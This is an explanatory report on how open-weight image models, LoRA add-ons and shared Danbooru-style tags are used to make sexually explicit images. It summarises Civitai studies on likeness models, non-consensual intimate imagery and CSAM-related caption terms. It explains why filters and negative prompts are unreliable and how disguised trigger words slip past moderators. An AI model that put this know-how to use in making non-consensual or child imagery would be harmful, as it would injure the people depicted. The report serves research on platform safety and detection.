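# Sexually explicit images from open-weight models: shared prompts, tags and add-ons, and the evidence on safeguards and harm

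## How open-weight image models, prompts and add-ons work

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. What it can draw depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. An open-weight model has weights that the public can download. Anyone who has them can run the model on a private computer, alter it and share the altered version. The best-known examples are Stable Diffusion, a family of models from the company Stability AI, and Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024.

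Large online communities publish prompts, altered versions of these models and small add-on files. Much of this material is for making explicit content, which here means any sexual imagery, lawful or not. The tools work the same way whatever the image shows, so neutral examples are enough to explain them.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion and its relatives are diffusion models, whose training starts with captioned pictures. Stability AI's *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a paper filed with the US House of Representatives, explains that a model learns from many such pictures what "fur" looks like on a dog, or "ripples" on water. The paper also shows a generated hand with nine fingers. According to the company, the model had learned that a hand is a flesh-coloured thing with some number of appendages, and it had no database of hands to check for the right number.

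The training exercise is simple to state. The training program takes a picture $z_0$, mixes random noise $\varepsilon$ into it, and has the network estimate the noise that went in. Tsoumplekas, Bounareli and Argyriou (2026), in *Training-Free Multi-Concept LoRA Composition with Prompt-Aware Weighting*, write the mixture as

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises, so that a low $t$ means a slightly grainy picture and a high $t$ means almost pure static. The program compares the network's estimate, $\varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$, with the true noise and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference. The letter $c$ stands for the caption, which the network receives as a hint.

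To generate an image, the software fills a grid with random noise, has the network estimate that noise, subtracts part of the estimated noise and repeats these steps. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) used 30 rounds in their experiments for *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*. Models built for speed need eight or fewer, according to Guo and Du's *VSF* (2025). A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so using the same model, prompt, settings and seed produces the same picture or a nearly identical one.

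The first diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which was slow. Training the most powerful of them often took hundreds of days of processor time, according to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The design in that paper, which became Stable Diffusion, compresses the picture first. An encoder shrinks the picture to a smaller grid called a latent. If each side shrinks by a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. All the noising and denoising happens on the latent, and a decoder expands the finished latent into a full-size image. The compression drops fine detail that the eye barely registers, so the heavy computation goes into the content of the scene. This saved enough computation to bring the technique within reach of home computers. The first public version needed 6.9 gigabytes of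 graphics memory, according to Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*.

### How the prompt steers each step

Before the first step, a text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or parts of words), looks up a list of numbers for each token, and processes these lists together, so that "red" in "a red teapot on a wooden table" bears on the teapot more than on the table. The denoising network then draws on the result at every step, through a calculation called cross-attention:

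$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$ comes from the half-finished picture, and $K$ and $V$ come from the text. The product $QK^T$ scores how well each patch of the picture matches each token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the lists being compared, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into shares that add up to one. Each patch then receives a blend of the text information in $V$, weighted by those shares. A patch where a spout is forming takes most of its text information from the token "teapot".

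In newer models such as Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, text and image influence each other, rather than the influence running one way. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how both pass through the same layers side by side. Words in a prompt still steer the picture towards features of the training images that had those words in their captions. A user who knows how the captions were worded, often as tags from a fixed vocabulary, can therefore control the result more precisely than one who writes ordinary sentences.

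### Guidance and negative prompts

A model that relies on the caption hint alone follows the prompt rather loosely. The standard remedy, classifier-free guidance, comes from two Google researchers, Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the program blanks out the caption at random for some of the examples, so that a single network learns to estimate noise both with a caption and without one. At generation time the software makes both estimates and exaggerates the difference between them:

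$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the blank caption and $s$ for the guidance scale, which the user sets. At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $s=1$ the formula returns the ordinary captioned estimate. Above 1, the result goes past the captioned estimate, further from the blank one. For example, if the network estimates 0.2 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.3 with it, then at $s=7$ the software uses $0.2 + 7 \times 0.1 = 0.9$. (Ho and Salimans write the formula as $(1+w)$ times the captioned estimate minus $w$ times the blank one, with $s = 1+w$.) Stronger guidance gives images that fit the prompt better but vary less.

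Both closed and open systems use this technique. *Generative Models* (2026), a technical overview, lists OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the models that adopted it. But with an open-weight model, the user runs the calculation. In *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, guidance is one line of code in a short loop that any reader can edit.

A negative prompt, which names what to avoid, enters the formula in place of the blank caption. With $p_+$ for the ordinary prompt and $p_-$ for the negative one,

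$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,p_-) + s\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,p_+) - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,p_-)\big]$$

Multiplying out the formula gives the negative estimate a weight of $1-s$. At a scale of 7, this weight is −6, so each step moves away from what $p_-$ describes. Guo and Du credit the discovery to the user community.

Negative prompts are less dependable than the algebra suggests. Ban and colleagues tracked the model's attention between each word and the parts of the picture at each step. When "glasses" was in the ordinary prompt for a portrait of a woman, the attention for that word focused on her face within the first four steps. When it was in the negative prompt, this took until the eighth. The estimates from the two prompts are combined only by subtraction, so a negative word has nothing to cancel until the ordinary prompt has begun to produce the object. Across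 ten pairs of prompts and ten seeds, the influence of negative nouns peaked at about the fifth step, and that of negative adjectives levelled off around the tenth. A negative prompt applied only in the first few steps could even produce an object that would otherwise have been absent.

Writing the exclusion into the ordinary prompt tends to work less well than using a negative prompt. Guo and Du note that a request for a scientist who is not wearing glasses often produces one who is, sometimes more often than a plain request for a scientist does, and Ko and colleagues cite similar reports. The fastest models usually run with guidance switched off, so the standard negative prompt can't be applied. Guo and Du tested alternatives on 200 deliberately awkward pairs, such as a bicycle with "wheels" as the negative prompt. Ordinary guidance on slower models scored 0.300 for leaving out the unwanted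 item. Their own method, on fast models, scored 0.420, or 0.545 at a stronger setting that put avoidance first. These tests used everyday objects, but they all indicate that a negative prompt makes unwanted content less likely and does not guarantee that it won't appear. On a home computer, the user also decides whether to use a negative prompt at all.

### Checkpoints, new words and LoRA files

A checkpoint is a complete set of weights that can generate images by itself. The first public Stable Diffusion checkpoint was a single file of a few gigabytes. Users can change a checkpoint by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a narrower set of pictures. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of someone who fine-tunes a model on photographs of cows to get better pictures of livestock. Fine-tuning produces another checkpoint as large as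 the first, so a big collection of specialised checkpoints takes up a lot of storage and is slow to share.

Textual inversion, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged. In *An Image is Worth One Word*, Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) took three to five pictures of an object and searched for a single list of numbers that, when added to the text encoder's dictionary as a new word, would lead the model to reproduce those pictures. Users can then put the new word in a prompt like any other, for example to request an oil painting of the object or a photograph of it on a beach.

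Gal and colleagues compared learned words with written descriptions. They asked people to describe the same objects well enough for an artist to recreate them, in at most 12 words or at most 30. Images made from those descriptions had the main features but lost finer ones, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. Images made with the learned word kept these details. A learned word cannot enable the model to draw anything new, because it doesn't change the model's weights. It can only specify more exactly something the model can already draw.

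Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lies between the two and has become the usual form for an add-on. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models. Much of a neural network consists of large tables of numbers, called matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W$ and learns a correction, which it stores as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. For example, a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix holds 1,048,576 numbers. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ each hold 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 numbers, so the add-on stores 16,384 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many. This method reduces storage for every matrix that the add-on changes.

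Such a large reduction works because adapting a trained model seems to require only a simple change. Hu and colleagues started from this hypothesis and found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on several language models. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model and changes it only as much as fitting the new pictures requires. On GPT-3, then a very large language model, the file for one adapted version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred versions needed about 354 gigabytes including the shared original, compared with about 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Image models are much smaller, but LoRA saves storage in the same way.

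### Why small files spread and combine

An add-on works only with a compatible checkpoint. Many users already have one of a few popular checkpoints, so only the add-on has to be shared. Add-ons upload quickly, fit in a message or on a memory stick, and take up little storage, so people collect them in numbers that would be impractical for full checkpoints.

Software can combine add-ons by adding their corrections to the original weights. With one add-on for the teapot and another for a watercolour style, the new weights are $W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$. The software can also multiply either correction by a fraction to weaken it, or subtract both to recover the original model. *Cached Multi-Lora Composition for Multi-Concept Image Generation* (2025) describes merging by addition and negation as one of several established methods. A user can save the combined weights and publish them as a new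 checkpoint, which others then build on.

Simply adding the corrections from several add-ons together can work poorly because each was trained separately. The features of one concept can leak into another or spoil both, which researchers call interference. Tsoumplekas and colleagues review the attempts to reduce it. One approach activates a single add-on at each denoising step and rotates through the set. Another keeps them all active and averages their noise estimates. Their own method weights each add-on by how much its associated words matter to the meaning of the prompt. It did better than equal weights on a standard test set, including at preserving characters' identities. None of these methods needs further training, so people who couldn't train an add-on themselves can still combine several.

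### What a sharing platform adds

Most of this exchange happens on sharing platforms, most prominently Civitai and Hugging Face. Hugging Face is a general repository for machine-learning models, while Civitai specialises in image generation and has social-network features. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, collected Civitai's records from late 2022 to the end of 2024 and counted 9,948 checkpoints and 221,304 add-ons, or about 22 add-ons per checkpoint.

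On Civitai, each model has a page with its creator's description, searchable tags, the base model it needs and a download count. Galleries show what users have made. The platform sorts images into five levels, loosely modelled on film ratings, from images suitable for all ages to the most extreme sexual or violent material.

Many images in the galleries include a record of how their makers produced them: the prompt and negative prompt, the seed, the guidance scale, the number of steps, and the checkpoint and add-ons, which it identifies by number or by a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file). A visitor can download the same files, copy the settings and get nearly the same picture, then change one word to see its effect. Wagner and Cetinic used this repeatability to compare ten popular checkpoints. They gave each one the same one-word prompts, settings and starting noise, so that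 any difference between the pictures came from the checkpoints. Some add-on files also contain a record written during training, from which the two researchers could work out which automatic tagger had labelled the training pictures.

A newcomer can therefore start from someone else's finished result, with little understanding of the formulas above. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain with a loop, in which developers release a model, platforms distribute it, users modify it and upload their variants, and other users modify those in turn. Some variants end up in simple applications whose customers may never learn which model the application uses.

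### The release of August 2022

None of this would have been possible with DALL-E 2, the leading image generator of early 2022. OpenAI released it in April of that year and kept the weights on its own servers. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the company reported filtering sexual material out of the training data, blocking explicit prompts and celebrity names, checking finished images, requiring registration and suspending suspicious accounts. Because every request went through its servers, OpenAI could also tighten the rules at any time. Researchers later got some explicit images past these controls, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

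Stability AI first released Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers. On 18 August 2022, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported unease that the system lacked DALL-E 2's filters against images of public figures. Four days later, Stability AI publicly released the code and weights, which would run on most recent consumer hardware, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022). The licence prohibited unlawful and exploitative uses, and the package included a safety filter whose settings users could adjust. Stability AI told users that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility". It made the same argument to Congress in 2023, comparing its models to paintbrushes and Photoshop and saying that the user "ultimately determines the content and usage" of what the tool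 produces.

That accurately describes who holds control, but Kamachee and colleagues argue that it does not settle who bears responsibility. In their view, a developer who trains on poorly filtered data and releases the weights without effective safeguards contributes foreseeably to the abuse that follows.

According to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, publishing a model's weights widens access and lets users customise the model and run it locally without sending data to anyone, but the developer can no longer withdraw it or, by default, see how people use it. A company can ask platforms to stop distributing a file, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies and can share them directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says people can modify open weights arbitrarily,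 use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly.

Many people run open-weight models on rented or hosted machines, which leaves the hosting companies some control. A company knows which models it is hosting, so it can refuse some of them and monitor their use. Open weights also have benefits, including privacy for sensitive work, independent research, and more people having a say in what a model may produce. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what closed models and older tools already made possible. They looked at seven kinds of misuse, including non-consensual sexual imagery, and found that earlier studies had not clearly measured the marginal risk for most of them.

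### Four kinds of explicit content

"Explicit" describes what a picture shows, not whether anyone has been wronged. Judging that requires considering four kinds of material separately.

Lawful adult content shows adults who are invented or who have agreed to be depicted. In many places adults may make and view such images, though the limits differ by country. Hawkins and colleagues labelled models for sexual content separately from models of identifiable people, because the people in a sexual image may be entirely AI-generated.

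Fictional characters come from comics, games, animation or a user's imagination. They account for much of the activity on Civitai. Wagner and Cetinic found the tag "character" on about half of all models there and "anime" on about a third, although both tags also cover much non-sexual content. Copyright and platform rules may apply to sexual images of fictional characters, but no real person's consent is needed. Sexual imagery of a child character belongs with child sexual abuse material, even though countries differ in how their criminal law treats drawings.

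Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude imagery of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. A likeness model is a checkpoint or add-on that reproduces a particular real person's appearance. People make likeness models of themselves, or for portraits and parody, so a likeness model is not NCII in itself. But combined with a model's ability to generate nudity, it makes NCII of that person possible.

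Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors, including AI-generated imagery, regardless of consent. Some researchers, including Kamachee and colleagues, count CSAM as part of NCII, so their totals are not directly comparable with those of studies that count the two separately.

One technical ability serves all four because the model works only with appearances. In training, it learns how bodies, faces, clothes and drawing styles look and how to combine them on request, and an add-on's two thin matrices record a change to those appearances. The formulas above have no term for whether a person exists, how old they are or what they agreed to. A picture of an invented adult and a non-consensual picture of a real one can be identical in every respect that a nudity detector measures, so blocking nudity also blocks lawful work, and allowing it lets NCII through. To tell the two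 apart, a moderator has to know who the picture shows and whether that person consented. Apparent age, unlike consent, is visible in the image, though it is often hard to judge in a stylised one.

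## Studies of tags and prompts

Prompts work best when they use the wording of the training captions, so communities that share open-weight models have settled on common vocabularies. Researchers have studied these vocabularies in the training captions that some add-on files still contain and in the prompts that users publish with their images.

### How a tag becomes a control

Suppose a group of landscape enthusiasts wants a model that draws mountain lakes. They collect 50,000 pictures and caption them in ordinary English. One person writes "a lake at sundown" and another writes "evening light over the water". Both describe the same orange sky, but the training examples of that sky are split between the two phrases. A fixed vocabulary avoids this because everyone uses the tag "dusk" for that sky and "reflection" for a mirrored shoreline, and adds each tag whenever the feature appears, and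 only then.

Training then ties the tag to the feature. When the caption contains "dusk", a noise estimate that allows for an orange sky is more accurate, so the training program adjusts the weights to favor such estimates. The trees and boats in these pictures vary, but the orange sky is in all of them, so after enough examples the tag stands for the sky and little else. Typing "lake, mountain, dusk" produces an orange sky, deleting "dusk" usually removes it, and putting "dusk" in the negative prompt makes it even less likely.

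The tag usually keeps working in related files. If the landscape checkpoint is fine-tuned on pictures of fjords, its weights already link "dusk" to an orange sky, and brief further training leaves most such associations intact. A watercolour add-on for the same checkpoint stores only changes to those weights, so "dusk" still produces an orange sky, but in watercolour. A prompt copied from one gallery therefore tends to work across a family of checkpoints and add-ons, though it may have much less effect in a family trained on differently worded captions.

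In *Illustrious*, Park, Koh and colleagues (2024) applied an add-on made for the first version of their tag-trained illustration model to a much later version, which still drew the intended character. Their evidence is a pair of sample pictures, so it doesn't establish how often this works.

They also describe where tags fail. Their model could draw a sword or stained glass accurately, but it had trouble drawing someone covering a wound with the left hand, because too few training pictures showed that. The tag "doctor" referred to both a profession and a particular fictional character, and the model mixed them up. A list of tags also gives little information about where people stand or which of two people is holding an umbrella. Later versions of the model added captions in full sentences for this reason.

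### Danbooru and explicitness labels

Many of these tags come from Danbooru, an English-language image database that launched in May 2005 and specialises in Japanese-style illustration. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) describes it as a wiki-style site known for detailed tagging, where explicit pictures are a significant but not dominant part. Its users label each picture's characters, scene, source work and artist. Park and colleagues report that a public dataset drawn from the site has over 8 million images. It gives model developers years of fairly consistent labelling free.

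The vocabulary reflects what its users wanted to find. Wagner and Cetinic note that it has many sexually explicit terms and comparatively few for nature or art history. The pictures also show far more female characters than male ones. An early version of Park and colleagues' model had trouble with a prompt for a boy who was a doctor, which they attribute partly to this imbalance.

Developers can also include in each caption a rating of how explicit the picture is overall. In Park and colleagues' captions, the rating comes after the number of people and the character names, and before the general tags. The model learns a rating the same way it learns a tag such as "dusk", from what the pictures with that label have in common, which for a rating is their level of nudity or sexual content. Adding the safest rating to a prompt therefore moves the result towards the pictures labelled safe, and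 adding the most explicit rating moves it in the opposite direction.

Park and colleagues used such labels as a safety measure. Developers often omit random tags from captions during training so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them, but the team found that this occasionally led to provocative pictures. A plausible reason is that when a caption omits the tag for nudity, the model learns to associate nudity with captions that don't mention it. They therefore always kept explicit tags in the captions. Explicit content then depended on words that a user could leave out or counteract, and the team reported that this effectively prevented inappropriate output. They published no rates from before or after the change, so the size of the effect is unknown. The method also relies on the person writing the prompt, because the model can still produce explicit content.

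### Trigger words

People who make add-ons often need a label for something that has no tag, such as a particular lighthouse. They choose a trigger word and put it in the training captions, and users later put the same word in their prompts to generate images of the lighthouse. The trigger word is often an invented string of letters and digits, since that has no earlier meaning to interfere with the new one.

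The choice of trigger word is arbitrary. For *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026), researchers trained pairs of add-ons for 29 identities (19 real people and 10 synthetic) on each of two model families. Both add-ons in a pair were trained on the same images with the same settings, but one had a readable trigger that revealed the identity and the other had a string that didn't.

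Uninformative triggers are also common outside the laboratory. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *What Lurks Within?*, examined the trigger words of Civitai add-ons for celebrities, cartoon characters, video games and films, and found that a large portion were not English words. They also compared triggers with the sample images using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits a picture, and found that many fitted only weakly. Some creators leave the trigger off the model's page or disguise it. A moderator who searches model pages for suspicious words will therefore miss some files, and even a correctly listed trigger may give little indication of what the add-on draws.

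### The captions behind popular add-ons

Writing captions by hand is slow, so many people who train add-ons use an automatic tagger. Wagner and Cetinic describe two main types. The first, CLIP Interrogator, compares a picture with a vocabulary of artists, media and art movements, and writes a caption in full sentences. Its vocabulary has a few terms for violence and no explicit sexual ones. The second, trained on Danbooru, produces a string of short tags, such as "red dress, white background". Popular training programs include taggers of this type.

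To find which type people used, the two researchers took the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai and compared any captions stored in the files with the characteristic wording of each type. Requiring at least five matches, they identified the tagging system for about 11,000 models. They also built a taxonomy of 35,559 Danbooru tags to pick out the sensitive ones.

| What Wagner and Cetinic looked for | Share |
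|---|---|
| Captions that matched Danbooru's vocabulary | Over 70% |
| Captions that matched CLIP Interrogator | 14% |
| At least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category, among models with readable captions | About half |
| Danbooru-derived tags, among likeness models | 42.6% |

Of the models with readable captions, about 5.6% contained terms that typically refer to sexualised depictions of minors, and 2.1% contained a term for rape.

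The paper doesn't state exactly which group of models each of these percentages refers to. The researchers counted a model if any caption contained even one sexual tag, so "about half" is not the share of add-ons made for explicit images. A Danbooru-derived tag may be non-sexual, such as "red dress". Matching by vocabulary also can't show whether an automatic tagger or a person wrote the tags. Most of the 40,000 models had no captions that the researchers could trace to either system.

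Even so, the figures fit a simple account of how one community's habits spread to unrelated projects. For example, a hiker who wants an add-on of herself for illustrated travel diaries might run the tagger that came with her training program. The tagger can only return tags from its list, and it learned when to use them from drawings on an imageboard. It has few tags for the mountains behind her and many for her hair, clothes, pose and body. Training then links her appearance to those tags, so prompts written by people who draw anime characters will also work on her add-on, although she didn't choose the vocabulary. The 42.6% figure matters because the vocabulary that describes the real people in likeness models developed around fictional characters.

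Wagner and Cetinic go further and argue that automatic taggers normalise sexualised depictions. Their data can't establish this, because a sexual tag may mean either that the tagger mislabelled an ordinary training picture or that it correctly labelled an explicit one. Telling these cases apart would require comparing captions with the training pictures, which most creators don't disclose.

A tagger with a sexual vocabulary can also help block abusive images. Haidra, which provides decentralised computing power for image generation, uses a Danbooru-based tagger to recognise and block them on its hardware. A tagger without sexual terms, such as CLIP Interrogator, would be less suited to this.

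The caption study covers Civitai up to January 2025, and the add-ons may have changed since. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, surveyed 63,288 add-ons on one large, unnamed platform. About 69% were for Flux models, which Park and colleagues list among those that take prompts in natural language. Only 21% had a detailed training record with information on captions and trigger words. Wagner and Cetinic's method would therefore not work on most of these files, and Danbooru tags may be less common in them.

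### What people ask for

Unlike the captions used to train add-ons, prompts record what users requested. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) analyses the first large collection from Civitai, which covers 6,546,165 images posted between October 2023 and April 2024. The researchers split the prompts at the commas into short phrases, such as "simple background", and kept those that occurred at least 500 times, leaving about 19,000 phrases from ordinary prompts and 11,000 from negative ones. A language model converted each phrase into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for phrases of similar meaning. Other software placed the phrases on a flat map and marked the dense clusters, which the researchers named after their most characteristic words.

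The ordinary prompts fell into about 100 topics, many of them overlapping. People, especially women, were the main subject, and anime characters were common. Many phrases described bodies, skin and hair, and sexuality and nudity were a prominent group. Other topics included camera lenses, lighting, colour and artists' names, though no artist appeared in much more than 1% of prompts in any period. The two most frequent phrases, "masterpiece" and "best quality", described image quality rather than sex or subject matter.

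Negative prompts covered about 70 topics, and users mostly wrote them to avoid flaws in the image. The most common phrase was "bad anatomy", followed by "watermark", and others named blur, extra limbs or unpleasant expressions. Some phrases referred to nudity or sexual anatomy. A few of these name only a body part, which may mean the user wanted no nudity. Others name a fault, such as a wrong shape or a duplicate, which suggests the user wanted nudity drawn properly. The number of sexual words in negative prompts is therefore a poor measure of how many people were trying to avoid explicit images.

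The clusters group phrases, not whole requests, so they don't measure the explicit share of prompts either. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues estimated that share from Civitai's own ratings of the images. The share rated above PG-13 rose from 55% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024. Using a longer series, Wagner and Cetinic found that the explicit share reached 80% by the end of December 2024. Civitai assigns these ratings with Amazon's image-recognition service, other classifiers and some human review. Such classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men, and most of the people in Civitai's images are women, so the true share may be somewhat lower. That error would not produce a steep rise unless the classifiers or the mix of subjects also changed.

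### Do shared phrases make images more alike?

A follow-up used the same seven months of records to ask how prompt language changed. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, removed non-English prompts and exact repeats, which reduced about 5.9 million prompts to 2.7 million distinct ones. One of their measures is the effective number of words:

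$$\text{ENW} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{w} p(w)\,\ln p(w)\Big)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the share of all words in the prompts that are the word $w$. If users used four words equally often, the effective number would be 4. If one word made up 97% of the text and the other three 1% each, it would be about 1.2. On Civitai, the effective number fell from around 3,500 in early 2024 to below 2,000 in April. Larger sets of prompts naturally contain more repetition, so the researchers also checked their measures on equal-sized monthly samples. In those samples, a score for repeated four-word sequences changed over time almost exactly as it did in the full data.

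They then looked for near-duplicates by comparing the first 20 words of each prompt. They used Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two prompts share divided by the number of distinct words across both, with a threshold of 0.8. The paper equates this with 16 shared words out of 20, but it actually takes 18. About two-thirds of some 2.5 million distinct prompts had a near-duplicate. The share was between 68% and 73% up to January 2024 and passed 83% in April.

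The range of topics grew much less than the number of distinct prompts per month, which rose by 69%. Using a topic method like the one used for Civiverse, the researchers found 72 topics in October and 89 in February. Users who resubmitted identical prompts in every month they were active made up 47% of all users and wrote 72% of the distinct prompts. In equal-sized samples, this group covered 71 topics, compared with 89 for users who never repeated a prompt, and it concentrated heavily on explicit imagery.

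The sharpest change came after January 2024, when a new model appeared. Its training captions used Danbooru-style tags along with labels for quality and explicitness. Combinations of these labels were absent from earlier prompts but appeared in 39.58% of prompts in February, so users evidently learned the new convention within weeks. However, the labels in the most common combinations were for quality, so the figure doesn't mean that 40% of prompts requested explicit content.

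De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic compared the images within clusters of related prompts to see whether similar prompts went with similar pictures. Image similarity had a correlation of 0.33 with shared words in the prompts and 0.43 with similarity in their meaning. Both correlations are modest. Someone who copies a prompt from a gallery often copies the checkpoint, add-ons and settings as well, and any of these can make two pictures alike. The researchers acknowledge that such factors affect the images, but call repeated language a significant driver. Their comparison didn't hold the other factors constant, so it supports an association but doesn't show that wording caused the resemblance.

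### A selected sample

All these collections contain only what people chose to publish. Civitai's data service provides only images that users posted, and De Rosa Palmini and colleagues expect that users generated far more. Failed attempts and images that users preferred to keep private are probably under-represented. Some images have no prompt because people made them on their own computers. Civitai's figures also don't represent everyone who generates images, because DALL-E and Adobe Firefly have strict rules against explicit content, which gives people who want it a reason to go to Civitai.

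Many posts also serve as advertisements for add-ons. *ImageGem* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer Civitai collection of about 4.9 million images and 2.9 million distinct prompts, with records up to January 2025. People who uploaded add-ons made about 35% of those images to show what their add-ons could do. These creators pick flattering examples and write prompts that suit their add-ons, so their posts are a poor guide to how ordinary users write prompts.

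ImageGem can't be used for a more recent figure on explicit content because Guo and colleagues ran every prompt through a toxic-text classifier and excluded images whose prompts scored above 0.2 for being unsafe. This filter makes sense for a dataset meant for training other systems, but it removes many of the prompts that a study of explicit content would need to count.

### What tags add and what the weights supply

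Several popular checkpoints produce nudity with no special vocabulary, shared prompt or request for it. Wagner and Cetinic compared ten popular checkpoints using the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". Most of the women came out nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. Two standard Stable Diffusion models showed a weaker bias of the same kind. One starting noise per checkpoint is too little to estimate rates reliably, but the results count against the claim that explicit output depends entirely on tagging conventions.

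Evidence from add-ons supports the same conclusion. Africa and colleagues trained add-ons on harmless subjects and built a classifier to recognise each subject from the weights alone. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.99 for add-ons trained with real captions and 1.00 for those trained with randomised ones. The training pictures therefore left detectable traces in the weights even when the captions were randomised. The test did not measure how easily a user could generate the subject with a prompt.

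In the reverse case, the phrase is clear but the model learned from too few matching pictures, as with Park and colleagues' wounded figure. No convention can make up for that, because a model's ability to draw something comes from its training pictures and the resulting weights.

A convention adds control over that ability. A tag with one settled meaning lets a user ask for a particular feature without changing the rest of the picture. The same tags work in many related checkpoints, so users can apply what they learned on one to another. Newcomers can also start from a published prompt, which saves them many failed attempts. These advantages apply to explicit and non-explicit images alike. They probably matter less for models that handle ordinary sentences well, although none of the studies above measured the difference.

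The two contributions are hard to separate completely, because the tags people use now help train later models' weights. Captioning explicit pictures consistently makes explicit content easier to request and also easier to leave out. When the captions are patchy, explicit content can appear in images even if the user didn't ask for it, which is the problem Park and colleagues set out to fix. The rush to new labels in February 2024 is also hard to interpret. The model that introduced them had new weights and new training pictures too, so we can't tell from the records how much of its appeal came from the labels.

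None of the studies cited here isolates the effect of sharing prompts and tags. Researchers could do so by giving comparable groups the same checkpoint and a neutral task, such as matching a reference landscape, and letting only one group see published prompts and tag lists. The difference in time and failed attempts would show how much sharing helps. If a platform began hiding prompts on some pages, researchers could also test the effect there. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether the rise in explicit images on Civitai was due to shared prompts, more capable checkpoints, or a change in who was using the site.

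## Counts of models and paid requests on sharing platforms

Researchers have used sharing platforms' public records of models and paid requests to estimate how many models reproduce a real person's likeness, how much of the activity is explicit and who takes part. Most of their figures describe Civitai before May 2025, when the site banned such models. The totals depend heavily on which labels each team counted.

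### Likeness models on Civitai

Hawkins and colleagues collected every Civitai model whose creator had tagged it "celebrity". They concluded from an initial check that these models were almost always meant to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person, usually named in the model's title. At the end of 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, with 14,908,183 downloads in total. Four in five were LoRA add-ons. The first appeared in November 2022, and creators uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024.

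Wagner and Cetinic used a different marker, a "person of interest" flag in each model's record. An earlier study, *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), counted likeness models in two ways, by a similar flag and by the themes of their tags.

| Study | Records up to | How it identified likeness models | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
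| Wei and colleagues | December 2023 | Flag | 13,516 | 15.53% of all models |
| Wei and colleagues | December 2023 | Theme of tags | 20,490 | 23.54% of all models |
| Hawkins and colleagues | December 2024 | Creator's "celebrity" tag | 34,439 | Not reported |
| Wagner and Cetinic | January 2025 | Flag, add-ons only | 33,804 | 15.27% of add-ons |

The two most recent counts cover the same platform at nearly the same date and must include many of the same files, so they shouldn't be added together. Neither paper reports how much the lists overlap. The two counts used different markers but gave totals within 2% of each other, so the figure of roughly 34,000 probably doesn't depend on one label. The earlier study found a much higher share because its tag themes included broad words such as "realism" and "model".

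Likeness models, as counted by the flag, made up about 15% of all models on the site in both 2023 and 2025, while their number grew two and a half times. The share was higher among Flux add-ons. In a narrower sample of models with at least 250 downloads, Hawkins and colleagues found that 44.3% of the Flux add-ons for December 2024 were likeness models.

### Whom the models depict

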